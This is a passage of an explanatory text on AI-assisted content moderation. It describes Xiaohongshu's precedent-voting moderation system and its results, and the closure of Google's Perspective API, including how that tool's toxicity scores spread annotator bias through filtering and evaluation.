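Examples barely helped the best models on Bluesky, but they may help more when a platform has thousands of them and must draw fine distinctions. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for these conditions, built at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. A language model first condenses a post into a structured description that keeps the suspicious phrases. The system then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of past decisions, and each case that is similar enough counts as a vote for its own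 label. If none is similar enough, the system sends the post to a person.

The data were 50,000 posts on hostility between men and women, which 20 expert moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. A revised policy then changed the labels of 10,000 posts. These are the average precision and recall over the four levels, measured on 5,000 posts kept for testing:

| Method | Original policy | Revised policy |
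|---|---|---|
| Model with policy text only | 50% / 50% | 46% / 46% |
| Model fine-tuned on labelled posts | 77% / 77% | 65% / 66% |
| Voting by precedents | 85% / 84% | 83% / 83% |

The precedents evidently showed the model where the experts drew the line between neighbouring levels, which the policy text alone did not, though a stronger model might have got more out of the text. The right-hand column is less impressive than it looks because the precedent system received the revised labels, while the fine-tuned model apparently wasn't trained on them. Updating the library avoids retraining, but experts still have to decide which old cases now need a different label.

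Voting by precedents is also a form of majority voting, with old cases in place of raters. If the library contains a dozen complaints about landlords that moderators wrongly marked as violations, they will outvote a correctly labelled one. Lu and colleagues warn that many near-identical cases can amplify correlated labelling errors in this way. The mistake is at least easy to trace, because a moderator can look up the cases that decided the outcome for a post and correct them, which nobody can do with a classifier's internal weights.

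### Where Perspective's scores went

Human ratings can also influence a language model before anyone asks it to rate something. Google's Perspective API, which grew out of the Wikipedia research by Wulczyn and colleagues, gave anyone free access to toxicity scores based on crowd workers' judgements. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. It closes on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers users no direct help moving to another tool.

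Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, surveyed 241 papers that used or studied it:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a detection system to evaluate | 83 |
| Grading or testing language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| Filtering training text for language models | 29 |
| As the subject of a critique | 18 |

Researchers also used Perspective's scores as labels to train other classifiers, and sometimes then graded those classifiers against Perspective. Suppose crowd workers mistake a harmless phrase in African American English for an insult. Perspective learns to score the phrase as toxic, and a developer who filters training text by score removes much of the writing that contains it. A language model trained on the filtered text learns from fewer examples of the dialect. If the developer then grades the model with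 Perspective, the score won't reflect this loss, and the model will score better if it avoids the phrase. If a platform later uses the model as a rater, the model's ratings could repeat the crowd's mistake while appearing to be independent.

Good evidence supports the separate steps, including Perspective's over-flagging of African American English and the effect of filtering on minority dialects. Nobody has measured how much error remains after all the steps, and Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their case for a self-reinforcing loop rests on qualitative evidence.

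The original mistakes are also hard to trace. Jigsaw didn't document who the annotators were, so outsiders can't tell whether a bias came from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments. It also retrained the model without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored a popular set of prompts for testing language models, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The new scores changed the ranking of 37 language models, although their outputs were the same.

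Closing Perspective won't remove its influence. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw published for competitions, so it applies the same idea of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that people can keep studying it. They recommend using the scores only to compare with older results, and using human labels for new evaluations where possible.
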